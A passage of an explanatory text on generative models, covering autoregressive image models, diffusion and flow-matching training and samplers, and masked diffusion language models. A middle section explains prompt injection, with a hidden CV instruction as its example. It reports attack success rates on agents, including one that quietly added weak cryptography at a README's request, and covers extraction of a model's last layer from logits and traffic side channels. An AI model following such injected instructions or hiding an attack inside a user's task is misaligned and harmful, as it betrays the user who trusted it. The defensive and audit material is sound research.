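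A 461-million-parameter model reached an FID of 3.08 when trained in raster order throughout and 3.01 when trained in random order throughout. Using random order for every image in the first half of training, then phasing it out, lowered the FID to 2.18. Random order alone hardly helped, so the improvement came from changing the order during training.

**MAR** (masked autoregressive modeling) does without the codebook. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive Image Generation without Vector Quantization*, use the continuous codes of an ordinary VAE, which lose less detail than quantised ones. There is no finite list of codes to assign probabilities to, so the main network outputs a vector $z$ for each position, and a small diffusion network turns noise into a token $x$ that suits it. Both networks train on the error in predicting the noise $\varepsilon$:

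$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,s}\left[\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_s \mid s, z)\|^2\right]$$

Here $x_s$ is the token with noise added at level $s$. MAR fills in positions in random order, often several at a time. Softmax temperature has no direct equivalent, so Li and colleagues scale the noise added during denoising. With 100 denoising steps for each of 256 tokens, one image takes 25,600 runs of the small network, according to *Fast Autoregressive Models for Continuous Latent Generation* (2025).

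Yu and colleagues compared the three designs on 256-by-256 ImageNet images, using one A100 chip:

| Model | Weights | Drawn in each step | Steps | FID | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR-d30 | 2.0 billion | One whole grid | 10 | 1.92 | 17.3 |
| RAR-XL | 955 million | One token | 256 | 1.50 | 8.3 |
| MAR-H | 943 million | A set of continuous tokens | 256 | 1.55 | 0.3 |

RAR is fast despite its 256 steps because it can store and reuse its calculations for earlier tokens, as language models do. MAR cannot, because each token also depends on later ones in the grid. MAR's speed depends heavily on the settings, though, and Li and colleagues report under 0.3 seconds per image with an FID below 2.0. VAR's often-quoted FID of 1.73 comes from generating extra images and rejecting the weaker ones.

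### What an exact likelihood makes possible

Anyone with the weights of a language model, VAR or RAR can calculate the exact probability of any token sequence in a single pass. A developer can use this to compare models on text they have not seen, or to find the low-probability words in an answer. A compression program can store a sequence of probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 6.6 bits for the three-token example.

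The same calculation turns a generator into a classifier. The user computes the probability of an image's tokens under each possible label, then applies Bayes' rule to get a probability for each label. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) does this with VAR.

An attacker testing whether a record was in the training data can use each token's probability as well as the record's total loss. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński et al., 2025) builds membership tests for image models from these per-token probabilities. MAR provides a denoising error for each token instead of a probability.

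An exact likelihood is easy to misread. For a tokenised image, it is the probability of the tokens, not the pixels, so two pictures that the tokeniser maps to the same grid get the same score. It also doesn't account for the sampling rule. If a service uses top-k and one token of a sequence is not among the $k$ most probable at its step, the service will never produce that sequence, regardless of the probability the model gives it. A high likelihood doesn't show that a text is good or true either, since GPT-2's most repetitive passages were also among its most probable.

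## Checking what token-by-token generation gives away

An autoregressive model takes in instructions and documents as one sequence, so text in a document can act as an instruction. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities can reveal part of its weights. It also usually sends its answer to the user while still generating it, so the size and timing of network packets can reveal the topic of a conversation despite encryption.

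### Why a document can act as an instruction

A recruiter might use a language model to check whether each CV meets a job's requirements, and an applicant might hide a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. If the model follows that instruction, the applicant has carried out a *prompt injection*. David C gives this example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Unlike poisoned text, which changes a model's weights during training, an injection only has to be in the input.

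Databases have a similar weakness, SQL injection. Developers can prevent it by sending commands and data separately, so the database never runs data as a command. David C argues that language models may never get an equally complete fix, because they have no separate channel for data.

This happens because the training loss depends only on the probability the model gave to each next token, not on who wrote a token or whether the model should obey it. If the recruiter's request fills the first 20 positions and the CV the next 480, all 500 tokens are the prefix for token 501. In training text, answers often follow questions and compliance often follows requests, so carrying out a request is often a likely continuation, wherever the request came from.

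Developers add the distinction between instructions and data afterwards. They put markers around each part of the input to show its role, such as a user's message or the output of a tool, and train the model to give tool output less authority. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the model has to learn how much they matter. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a formal measure of this separation, and every model tested fell well short. Rewording the prompt or training the model further either barely helped or made the model less useful.

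Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the cause in models' internal values. They wrapped the same neutral web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from those values. Because the text was the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. When they then tested it on text whose style and marker disagreed, its predictions mostly matched the style. A command on a web page that is written like a user's message therefore has much the same internal representation as a real user's message. The team also made 1,000 attempts to get *agents*, models that use tools to carry out tasks, to leak data. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time where the classifier showed the least confusion about roles and 70% of the time where it showed the most.

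### How often injections succeed

Success rates depend heavily on the attacker's persistence. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections from real websites and tried them on web-browsing agents. If an injection failed, an automated attacker revised it using the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts in total. The table shows the share of 1,024 tasks on which the attack succeeded, for four of the seven agents. The last two columns split the results after revision by what the attacker wanted to change.

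| Agent's model | As found | After revision | Aim: change the answer | Aim: change files, messages or other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Kimi K2 resisted the original injections better than Claude Sonnet 5 did, but it was three times as vulnerable after the injections were revised. A test with a fixed list of attacks can therefore rank models in the wrong order. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were tested only on the original injections.

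*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, so the organisers treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn.

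Even when each attempt has a low chance of success, an attacker who keeps trying can still succeed. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and the attacks that worked on it also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%. The slower rise suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

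Newer models resist prompt injection better on some tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a 2.0% chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for GPT 5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios.

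But a different test of the same model gave the opposite result. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) used simple tool-use tasks in which a model made different tool calls depending on whether it followed or resisted an injection. Injections succeeded every time against Opus 5 and at least 72.5% of the time against the five other models tested. The simple test environment may exaggerate the danger, but the result is a reason not to treat prompt injection as solved.

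Some injections aim to corrupt a document rather than take over an agent. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks on models that write compliance documents. The average success rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 84% to 90% for three small open-weight models. With the older GPT-4o, attempts to override its instructions succeeded 30% of the time, while attempts to falsify the content always did. A tester who tries only obvious commands would miss the model's weakness to falsified content.

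### Defences against injection

One defence is to screen pages before the agent reads them. Among the general-purpose models Chen and colleagues tried as detectors, GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score but flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. A small detector they trained for the purpose flagged only 1.35% of harmless pages in HTML form and caught about 98% of the injections. Even so, if one page in 1,000 contained an injection, about 93% of this detector's warnings would be false alarms.

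A model can also recognise an injection and still follow it. When an agent followed an injection, Chen and colleagues separately asked the same model about it, and in 74% of these cases the model flagged it as an attack. A good detection score is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe.

Developers can train models on attacks, as they do with image encoders. *SecPO* (2026) reports that this cut attack success rates about tenfold for Qwen3.6-27B. In 75 of the 140 attacks that still succeeded on one benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task. In one case, a project's README file contained an instruction to add an extra program that used a weak cryptographic function. The agent wrote and ran it alongside the repair the user had requested, so someone who checked only the repair would have missed the attack.

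Other defences change the instructions or the network:

- *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs. Strengthening the instructions was the most effective single defence it tried, but the effect on the agents' usefulness varied between models.
- *ASIDE* (2025) gives instructions and data different embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network. This marks every token as one or the other, and developers can add it to an existing model without repeating the original training. It made models more robust, but the application still has to label the two kinds of text correctly.
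- Safeguards around the model can help as well. For Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, VentureBeat reports that they lowered the success rate of a single attempt from 7.03% to 2.09%.

Since none of these stops every attack, David C recommends limiting the damage with ordinary software that the model cannot override. A model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An agent that reads emails from strangers, for example, should not be able to make payments while doing so. Checking logs of failed tool calls can also reveal an attack early, because attackers usually need several tries. An audit should record what the agent had permission to do, how many attempts the attacker made and whether the attacker adapted to the agent's responses.

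### What output probabilities reveal about the model

Some services return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. They help users measure a model's confidence, and they help testers who supply the start of a training document and check whether the model produces the rest. They can also reveal part of the model.

The last layer of a language model multiplies a vector $h$ of $d$ internal values by a matrix $W$, which gives one logit for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

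$$u = Wh$$

The number $d$, the model's *width*, is often a few thousand, while $V$ is usually tens of thousands or more. Suppose that $d = 2$ and $V = 5$. Every list of five logits is then $h_1w_1 + h_2w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two columns of $W$. However many prompts we try, all the lists lie in the same plane, so at most two of them are linearly independent. Someone who saw only the logits could work out that the width is 2.

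The same holds at full size. Put the logits from $n$ prompts side by side in a matrix $Q$, and the matching internal vectors in a matrix $H$. Then

$$Q = WH, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Q) \le d$$

With at least $d$ sufficiently varied prompts, the rank normally equals $d$. Rounding errors add many tiny singular values, so a tester counts the large ones before a sharp drop. Log-probabilities work almost as well as logits. For a given prompt, they differ from the logits by the same constant for every token, and subtracting a reference token's log-probability from each of the others removes it.

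Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, checked this on open models. For Pythia-1.4B, the number of large singular values rose with each query until it reached 2,048, the model's true width. Their estimates were within one of the true width for five of six models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

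Commercial services did not return full logit vectors, but OpenAI's returned the top five log-probabilities and let users add a *logit bias*, which makes chosen tokens more or less likely. An attacker could use both features to reconstruct the rest of the vector. With OpenAI's permission, the team recovered the widths of five OpenAI models, and the company confirmed them. Recovering the width cost $1 for ada (1,024) and $2 for babbage (2,048).

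They also recovered the whole last layer of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12, up to an unknown invertible matrix $G$. The logits do not determine $G$, because $Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h)$ for any invertible $G$. They estimated that extracting the last layers of two GPT-3.5 models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so. They saw no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, which are nonlinear, and no immediate practical use for the recovered last layer. The width gives a competitor a clue to the model's total size, though.

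After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block it or make it more expensive. The team suggested, as one option, refusing requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities. That makes the attack about ten times as expensive but does not prevent it, since an attacker can infer logits from the bias setting alone. Replacing the bias setting with a list of forbidden tokens would stop this attack, but developers would lose some legitimate uses of the setting. A tester auditing a service should check combinations of features, because each may seem harmless separately. The test is unnecessary for an open-weight model, whose last layer is already public.

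### What network traffic reveals about a conversation

Web encryption hides the content of a message but not its size. The usual methods make the encrypted message longer than the original by a small, fixed amount. If a service sends each token as soon as the model generates it, an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can see roughly how long each token is and when it arrived.

In *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this pattern reveals what a user asked about. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each version 100 times to 28 models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the target topic from packet sizes and timings alone, and tested them on 20 versions of the question not used in training.

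For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on the area under the precision–recall curve, where 100% means it ranked every target conversation above all the others. Packet sizes alone were usually enough to identify the target conversations.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected their results to a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find up to 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision. That precision is less certain than it looks, because it appears to rest on a test set of about 2,300 unrelated conversations, none of which caused a false alarm. A single false alarm would have lowered the projected precision to about 4.5%. A classifier that wrongly flagged one unrelated conversation in 2,300 would still pass such a test without error more than a third of the time.

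The study gives strong evidence that traffic reveals this topic, but weaker evidence that an observer could single out a few people in a large network. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about the projection, and point out that a real observer could collect more training data or watch the same person over several conversations.

They tested three fixes. The scores below are for GPT-4o mini, on which the fixes worked unusually badly.

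| Fix | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Add random text to vary packet sizes | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Insert fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the other models in that test, though it makes the text appear less smoothly. Fake packets keep the text flowing but double or triple the traffic. Adding random text disguises packet sizes but leaves the timing visible, though McDonald and Bar Or judged that it probably makes current attacks impractical.

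The researchers notified providers in June 2025 and collected all their published results before any fixes. OpenAI and xAI addressed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several did not respond. A provider can test its own service by recording encrypted answers on known topics, with and without the fix, and training a classifier on them. Sending each answer in one piece would hide the pattern of individual tokens, but an observer could still see the total length and the delay.

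### Text models that fill positions in any order

Masked diffusion language models start with blanks and can fill them in any order, often several at a time. Instructions and documents still share one sequence, so the risk of prompt injection remains. The rank argument also applies to any such model whose last layer computes logits from a vector with fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. Traffic may reveal less if the service sends finished blocks of text instead of single tokens. Safety training built for left-to-right generation may not carry over to these models, so an assessor should test separately whether it works on them.

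## Training a diffusion model and choosing a sampler

A diffusion model learns to estimate the noise in a corrupted example. After training, the developer decides how to turn those estimates into a new image, and can use ten network passes or a thousand without changing the weights.

### Adding noise and learning to predict it

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, introduced the version on which most later work builds, known as DDPM. It corrupts an image over 1,000 small steps, each of which shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise. The total effect of many such steps is also Gaussian, so training can jump straight to any step $t$:

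$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image and $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. The *signal share* $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to about 0.00004 at the last, where almost none of the image remains.

Take a single number, $x_0 = 2$, with a signal share of 0.64 and a noise draw of 0.5. The noisy value is $0.8 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.9$. If the network guesses that the noise was 0.4, we can rearrange the formula to get its estimate of the clean value:

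$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{1.9 - 0.6\times 0.4}{0.8} = 2.075$$

An error of 0.1 in the noise becomes an error of 0.075 in the clean value. At a signal share of 0.01, the same noise error would put the clean value off by almost 1. Estimates from very noisy images are therefore rough, which is why generation usually takes many steps.

The loss is the squared error of the noise guess:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\left[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2\right]$$

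One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw an image $x_0$ from the training set.
2. Draw a step $t$ at random from 1 to 1,000.
3. Draw the noise $\epsilon$ and compute $x_t$.
4. Give the network $x_t$ and $t$, and get its guess $\epsilon_\theta$.
5. Move the weights one gradient step down the squared error.

In practice, the network processes a batch of images at once, each with its own $t$ and noise.

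This loss is a simplified version of a bound on the likelihood. The exact bound contains the same squared errors but weights an error at step 2 more than 20 times as heavily as one at step 1,000. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights so that training would emphasise the harder task of removing heavy noise. On CIFAR-10, this improved the FID from 13.51 to 3.17, although the likelihood bound got slightly worse (3.75 bits per colour value instead of 3.70). Most of those bits describe details too fine for people to see, so a better likelihood doesn't necessarily mean better images.

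### What the network has learned: the score

The *score* of a distribution is the gradient of its log density, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$. It points in the direction the density rises fastest. For a standard Gaussian the score is $-x$, so at 1.9 it is −1.9, which points towards the peak at zero.

If we know the clean image, the possible noisy versions form a Gaussian centred on $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0$, and its score is

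$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t \mid x_0) = -\frac{x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0}{1-\bar\alpha_t} = -\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

In the example, this is −0.5/0.6, or −0.83. The score is the noise with its sign reversed and its size rescaled.

The network does not know the clean image, and many images could have led to the same $x_t$. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the noise in all those cases, weighted by how probable each one is. The score of the whole noisy distribution $p_t$ is the same weighted average of the individual scores. A network that minimises the expected loss over the data distribution therefore satisfies

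$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) = -\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t)$$

So the network learns which way to move a noisy image to make it more probable, without ever computing the probability itself.

### Random and deterministic samplers

The DDPM sampler starts from pure noise and repeats one update for every step from 1,000 down to 1:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - c_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad c_t = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

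Here $\alpha_t$ is $\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$. Each update removes part of the estimated noise and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise $z$, scaled by $\sigma_t$.

This is slow. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, reported that 50,000 images of only 32 by 32 pixels took about 20 hours on one graphics card, compared with less than a minute for a GAN. They also noticed that the training loss depends only on how noisy each $x_t$ is, and not on how one noisy version leads to the next. A developer can therefore change the sampler without retraining the network. Their alternative, DDIM, estimates the clean image and then mixes the estimated noise back in at a lower level $s$:

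$$x_s = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

In the example, moving to a signal share of 0.81 gives $0.9 \times 2.075 + 0.436 \times 0.4 \approx 2.04$. The level $s$ can be many steps away from $t$, and the update adds no new noise.

Song, Meng and Ermon compared the samplers on one network trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the FID for each sampler, with two settings of $\sigma_t$ for DDPM.

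| Network passes | DDIM | DDPM, less fresh noise | DDPM, more fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.36 | 41.07 | 367.43 |
| 20 | 6.84 | 18.36 | 133.37 |
| 50 | 4.67 | 8.01 | 32.72 |
| 100 | 4.16 | 5.78 | 9.99 |
| 1,000 | 4.04 | 4.73 | 3.17 |

DDIM is much better when there are few steps. With 1,000 steps, the noisiest sampler does best, because there are enough steps to remove the noise it adds. A better random sampler can overtake DDIM at far fewer steps. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) found that DDIM did better than the paper's own random sampler below 50 steps and worse at 50 or more. DDIM with about 50 steps is still a common setting, and *MAGiDiff* (2026), which generates maps of the Sun's magnetic field, gives that number as an example.

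To compare the variety of the two kinds of sampler, it helps to imagine infinitely many tiny steps. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, wrote the noising process as $dx = f\,dt + g\,dw$, where $f$ is a steady drift, $w$ is a random walk and $g$ is its strength. They showed that either of two equations reverses it:

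$$\text{random:}\quad dx = \left[f - g^2\,\nabla_x\log p_t(x)\right]dt + g\,d\bar{w}$$

$$\text{deterministic:}\quad dx = \left[f - \tfrac{1}{2}g^2\,\nabla_x\log p_t(x)\right]dt$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is a random walk that runs backwards in time. The second line is an ordinary differential equation (ODE), and DDIM is one way to solve it approximately. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) notes that the ODE and the random process have the same distribution at every noise level. With a perfect score and tiny steps, the two samplers would therefore produce equally varied images.

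The same starting noise can lead to very different images under DDPM, but under DDIM it determines the image completely, as *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) points out. A tester can therefore repeat a DDIM result exactly. Images generated from the same noise in 20 and 1,000 DDIM steps usually share their main features, so a developer can preview an image in a few steps before generating the final version. Running the sampler backwards can also recover the starting noise behind an image.

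With real networks and finite steps, the ODE can do worse than random sampling. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tested both with 1,000 steps. On one of their noise schedules, a basic ODE solver had an FID of 15.41, compared with 4.98 for random sampling. Doubling the ODE's steps lowered its FID to 10.54, so coarse steps caused much of the gap. With the DDPM schedule, the scores were close, at 3.59 for the ODE and 3.24 for random sampling. Anyone who changes the sampler should check recall as well as FID.

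Auditors can also follow an image along the ODE to compute its exact likelihood under the deterministic sampler, apart from numerical error. Diffusion training gives only a bound on the likelihood. The ODE calculation takes many network passes per image.

### Why a perfect fit would only copy the training set

The theory above assumes that the network learns the score of the true data distribution. Training can only average over a finite set of images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and the function that minimises this average exactly is the *empirical score*. Its estimate of the clean image is a weighted average of the training images:

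$$\hat{x}_0(x_t) = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

A training image gets a large weight if its shrunken version lies close to $x_t$. Suppose the training set consists of two numbers, −1 and 1, and $x_t$ is 0.4. At a signal share of 0.64, the estimate is 0.71, a blend of the two. At 0.99, the weight on 1 exceeds 99.99%, so the estimate is practically 1. As the noise disappears, the sampler ends at one of the two training values. It would never output 0.4, even if the training set came from a distribution that covered every value between −1 and 1.

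The same happens with images. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the empirical score recreates training examples unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. No image collection is that large, so a diffusion model produces new images only because its training stops before the loss reaches its minimum.

Several things keep the network from learning the empirical score exactly. A network with too few weights for its training set cannot represent this score, which changes sharply around every training image at low noise. A larger network could, but neural networks tend to learn smooth patterns before sharp ones. They therefore tend to learn the smooth part of the empirical score, which is close to the true score, before the sharp part, which depends on the particular training images. Bonnaire and colleagues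 found that, with a large enough training set, their models generated good faces long before they began to copy training images.

A lower training loss is not always better. Developers should also track the loss on images held back from training. If that loss rises while the training loss keeps falling, the network has begun to memorize particular training images.

### Flow matching

Flow matching keeps the idea of mixing data with noise but uses a simpler path. Let $s$ run from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean data). The mixture and the loss are

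$$x_s = (1-s)\,\epsilon + s\,x, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|v_\theta(x_s,s) - (x-\epsilon)\|^2\right]$$

The network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed that would carry the noise to the data along a straight line. If the clean value is 2 and the noise is 0.5, the halfway point is 1.25 and the velocity is 2 - 0.5 = 1.5. Moving at that velocity for the remaining half unit of time takes the value from 1.25 to 2. To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise and takes many short steps along the predicted velocity.

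Each training example has its own line, and the lines cross, but training still works. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proved that training on individual lines has the same gradient as training on the average velocity at each point, and that following the average velocity turns the noise distribution into the data distribution. The paper also showed that ordinary diffusion paths are a special case of this method. On ImageNet, straight paths gave better likelihoods and better images than the diffusion methods tested.

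Diffusion and flow matching are closely related. The noise implied by a predicted velocity is $x_s - s\,v_\theta$, so an auditor can compute a denoising error for a flow-matching model too. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) lists uses in images, video, speech, proteins and robotics, and *Unified Number-Free Text-to-Motion Generation Via Flow Matching* (2026) uses the straight-line version to generate human movement.

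Generation takes several steps even though the training lines are straight. At the start, $x_s$ is pure noise and contains no information about which image it belongs to, so the best velocity points to the average of all the data. One full step would turn every starting point into the same blurred average. The sampler's paths must bend away from that average, and following the bend takes several steps.

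### Latent diffusion

Training a latent diffusion model takes the same five steps, except that $x_0$ is the image's code from a frozen autoencoder, usually a VAE, instead of its pixels. Developers usually rescale the codes to a standard deviation of about 1, because the noise schedule is designed for data of roughly that scale.

To generate an image from a prompt, the system draws a noisy code, removes the noise over many passes and runs the decoder once. The denoising network receives features of the prompt at every pass, and most systems add guidance to strengthen the prompt's effect. The system uses the encoder only when the user supplies a picture to edit. It then typically encodes the picture, adds some noise and denoises the result. Adding more noise allows larger changes.

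Compression also affects audits. The denoising error measures how well the network predicts noise in the code, so it does not reflect details the encoder discarded. Testing a particular photograph requires the encoder as well as the diffusion network.

### Distillation to a few steps

*Distillation* trains a student network to do in a few passes what a teacher does in many. In *progressive distillation*, the teacher takes two DDIM steps, and the student learns to reach the same point in one. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round. Eight rounds reduce 1,024 steps to 4. Every point on one ODE path leads to the same final image, so *consistency training* trains the network to give the same output at neighbouring points along the path.

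Both methods rely on the deterministic sampler. If the teacher added fresh noise, the same starting point could lead to many different images, and a student trained with squared error would learn to produce their blurred average. Some developers also add an adversarial loss to sharpen the student's images. The student can also learn from its teacher's outputs to reproduce training images that the teacher has memorised, so it needs its own tests for copying.

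### Masked diffusion for text

Adding a little Gaussian noise to a word makes no sense, because nothing lies halfway between two tokens. Masked diffusion language models hide tokens instead. In one training step, the program draws a masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability $t$. The network then predicts all the hidden tokens in one pass. Kasa, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-dLLM++*, write the loss as

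$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[w(t)\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{masked}} -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_t)\right]$$

This is the cross-entropy loss of an autoregressive model, but computed only at the masked positions, and the network can use the text on both sides of each one. The weight $w(t)$ depends on the version of the method. At a masking rate of 0.3, about 300 tokens in a 1,000-token text are masked. At a rate of 1, every token is masked, which is how generation starts.

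To answer a prompt, the program places a row of masks after it. In each pass, the network gives probabilities for every masked position, and the program fills some of these positions, usually those with the most confident predictions. Filling four positions per pass takes a quarter as many passes as filling one.

Tokens filled in the same pass can contradict each other, as in the earlier "New Angeles" example, because the program chooses each without knowing the others. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?*, measured the cost on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

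| Tokens filled per pass | LLaDA-8B, correct answers | Dream-7B, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 54.4% | 49.4% |
| 4 | 46.4% | 35.0% |

High confidence gives some protection against choosing tokens that don't fit together. If a program fills $n$ tokens with confidences $c_1,\dots,c_n$, the probability that all of them are right is at least $\sum c_i - (n-1)$, however the tokens depend on each other. Any other combination differs in at least one token, so its probability is at most 1 minus the lowest confidence. If the first limit is greater than the second, the chosen combination must be the most probable one. For "New York" and "Los Angeles", each word has a confidence of 0.5, so the limits are 0 and 0.5. Because the first limit is not greater than the second, the program fills one word first.

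Kasa and colleagues use this test to decide how many tokens to fill. With confidences of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.75, the limits are 0.72 and 0.25, so all four tokens pass. An earlier rule based only on the lowest confidence would have filled three. The new rule raised speed by up to 37% at similar accuracy. The guarantee holds only if the model's confidences are accurate.

### How parallel text generation is in practice

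Masked models can fill positions in any order, but they mostly work from left to right. When Li and colleagues had Dream-7B start with the position where its prediction was most confident, that was the leftmost gap 92% of the time. They attribute this to training data in which each step of an argument builds on the one before. To test this, they trained Dream on examples with three independent solutions to each problem, followed by a summary. At four tokens per pass, it answered 60.9% of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 46.5% after training on the same solutions in the usual sequential form. The retrained model still did much better at one token per pass (83.6%).

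Zhong and colleagues compared eight masked models with autoregressive ones on 58 benchmarks and found that the masked models still performed worse. Most practical systems use *block diffusion*, which generates blocks of text from left to right and fills the positions within each block in parallel. The models that came closest to autoregressive accuracy used small blocks. One of them, OpenPangu-7B-Diffusion, did best with blocks of four tokens and only one token per pass, so it generated no tokens in parallel. When a larger model filled several tokens in one pass, they were mostly line breaks, punctuation and stock phrases. Being able to fill positions in any order did help with Sudoku, where the models tended to fill the easier squares first.

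Another remedy is to let the model revise its choices. In plain masked diffusion, a filled position never changes. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes two alternatives. *Remasking* hides some filled tokens again so that the network can predict them afresh. *Uniform-state diffusion* corrupts text with random tokens instead of masks, so every position can still change. If one pass produces "New Angeles", a later pass can correct one word based on the other. Revision takes time, though. On one quality score, remasking improved from 0.40 to 0.66 as the number of steps grew from 1,024 to 4,096, compared with 0.76 for an autoregressive model and 0.04 for plain masking.

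Google's open-weight DiffusionGemma, announced in June (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026, *DiffusionGemma*), starts from blocks of 256 random tokens. Google made it by retraining an autoregressive Gemma 4 model, using less than 10% of that model's training tokens, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). In Google's own tests, it generated 1,107 tokens per second, compared with 303 for the autoregressive model of the same size, but scored lower on every quality test (The Decoder, *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*). The speed figures are for a single user, a setting in which an autoregressive model leaves much of the chip idle while it waits for data from memory. DiffusionGemma uses that spare capacity, so a server whose chips are already busy with many users should gain less.

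Part of the quality gap may come from training rather than from the design. ByteDance and Renmin University trained iLLaDA, a masked model with 8 billion weights, from scratch on 12 trillion tokens. The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5* reports an average score of 63.9 for its base version, against 63.3 for the autoregressive Qwen2.5 7B. After both models were trained to follow instructions, iLLaDA scored 67.1 and Qwen2.5 scored 77.1. iLLaDA's developers attribute this gap to reinforcement learning, which only Qwen2.5 received. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how iLLaDA would fare against newer autoregressive models.

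## Steering a diffusion model with guidance, and how guidance is misused

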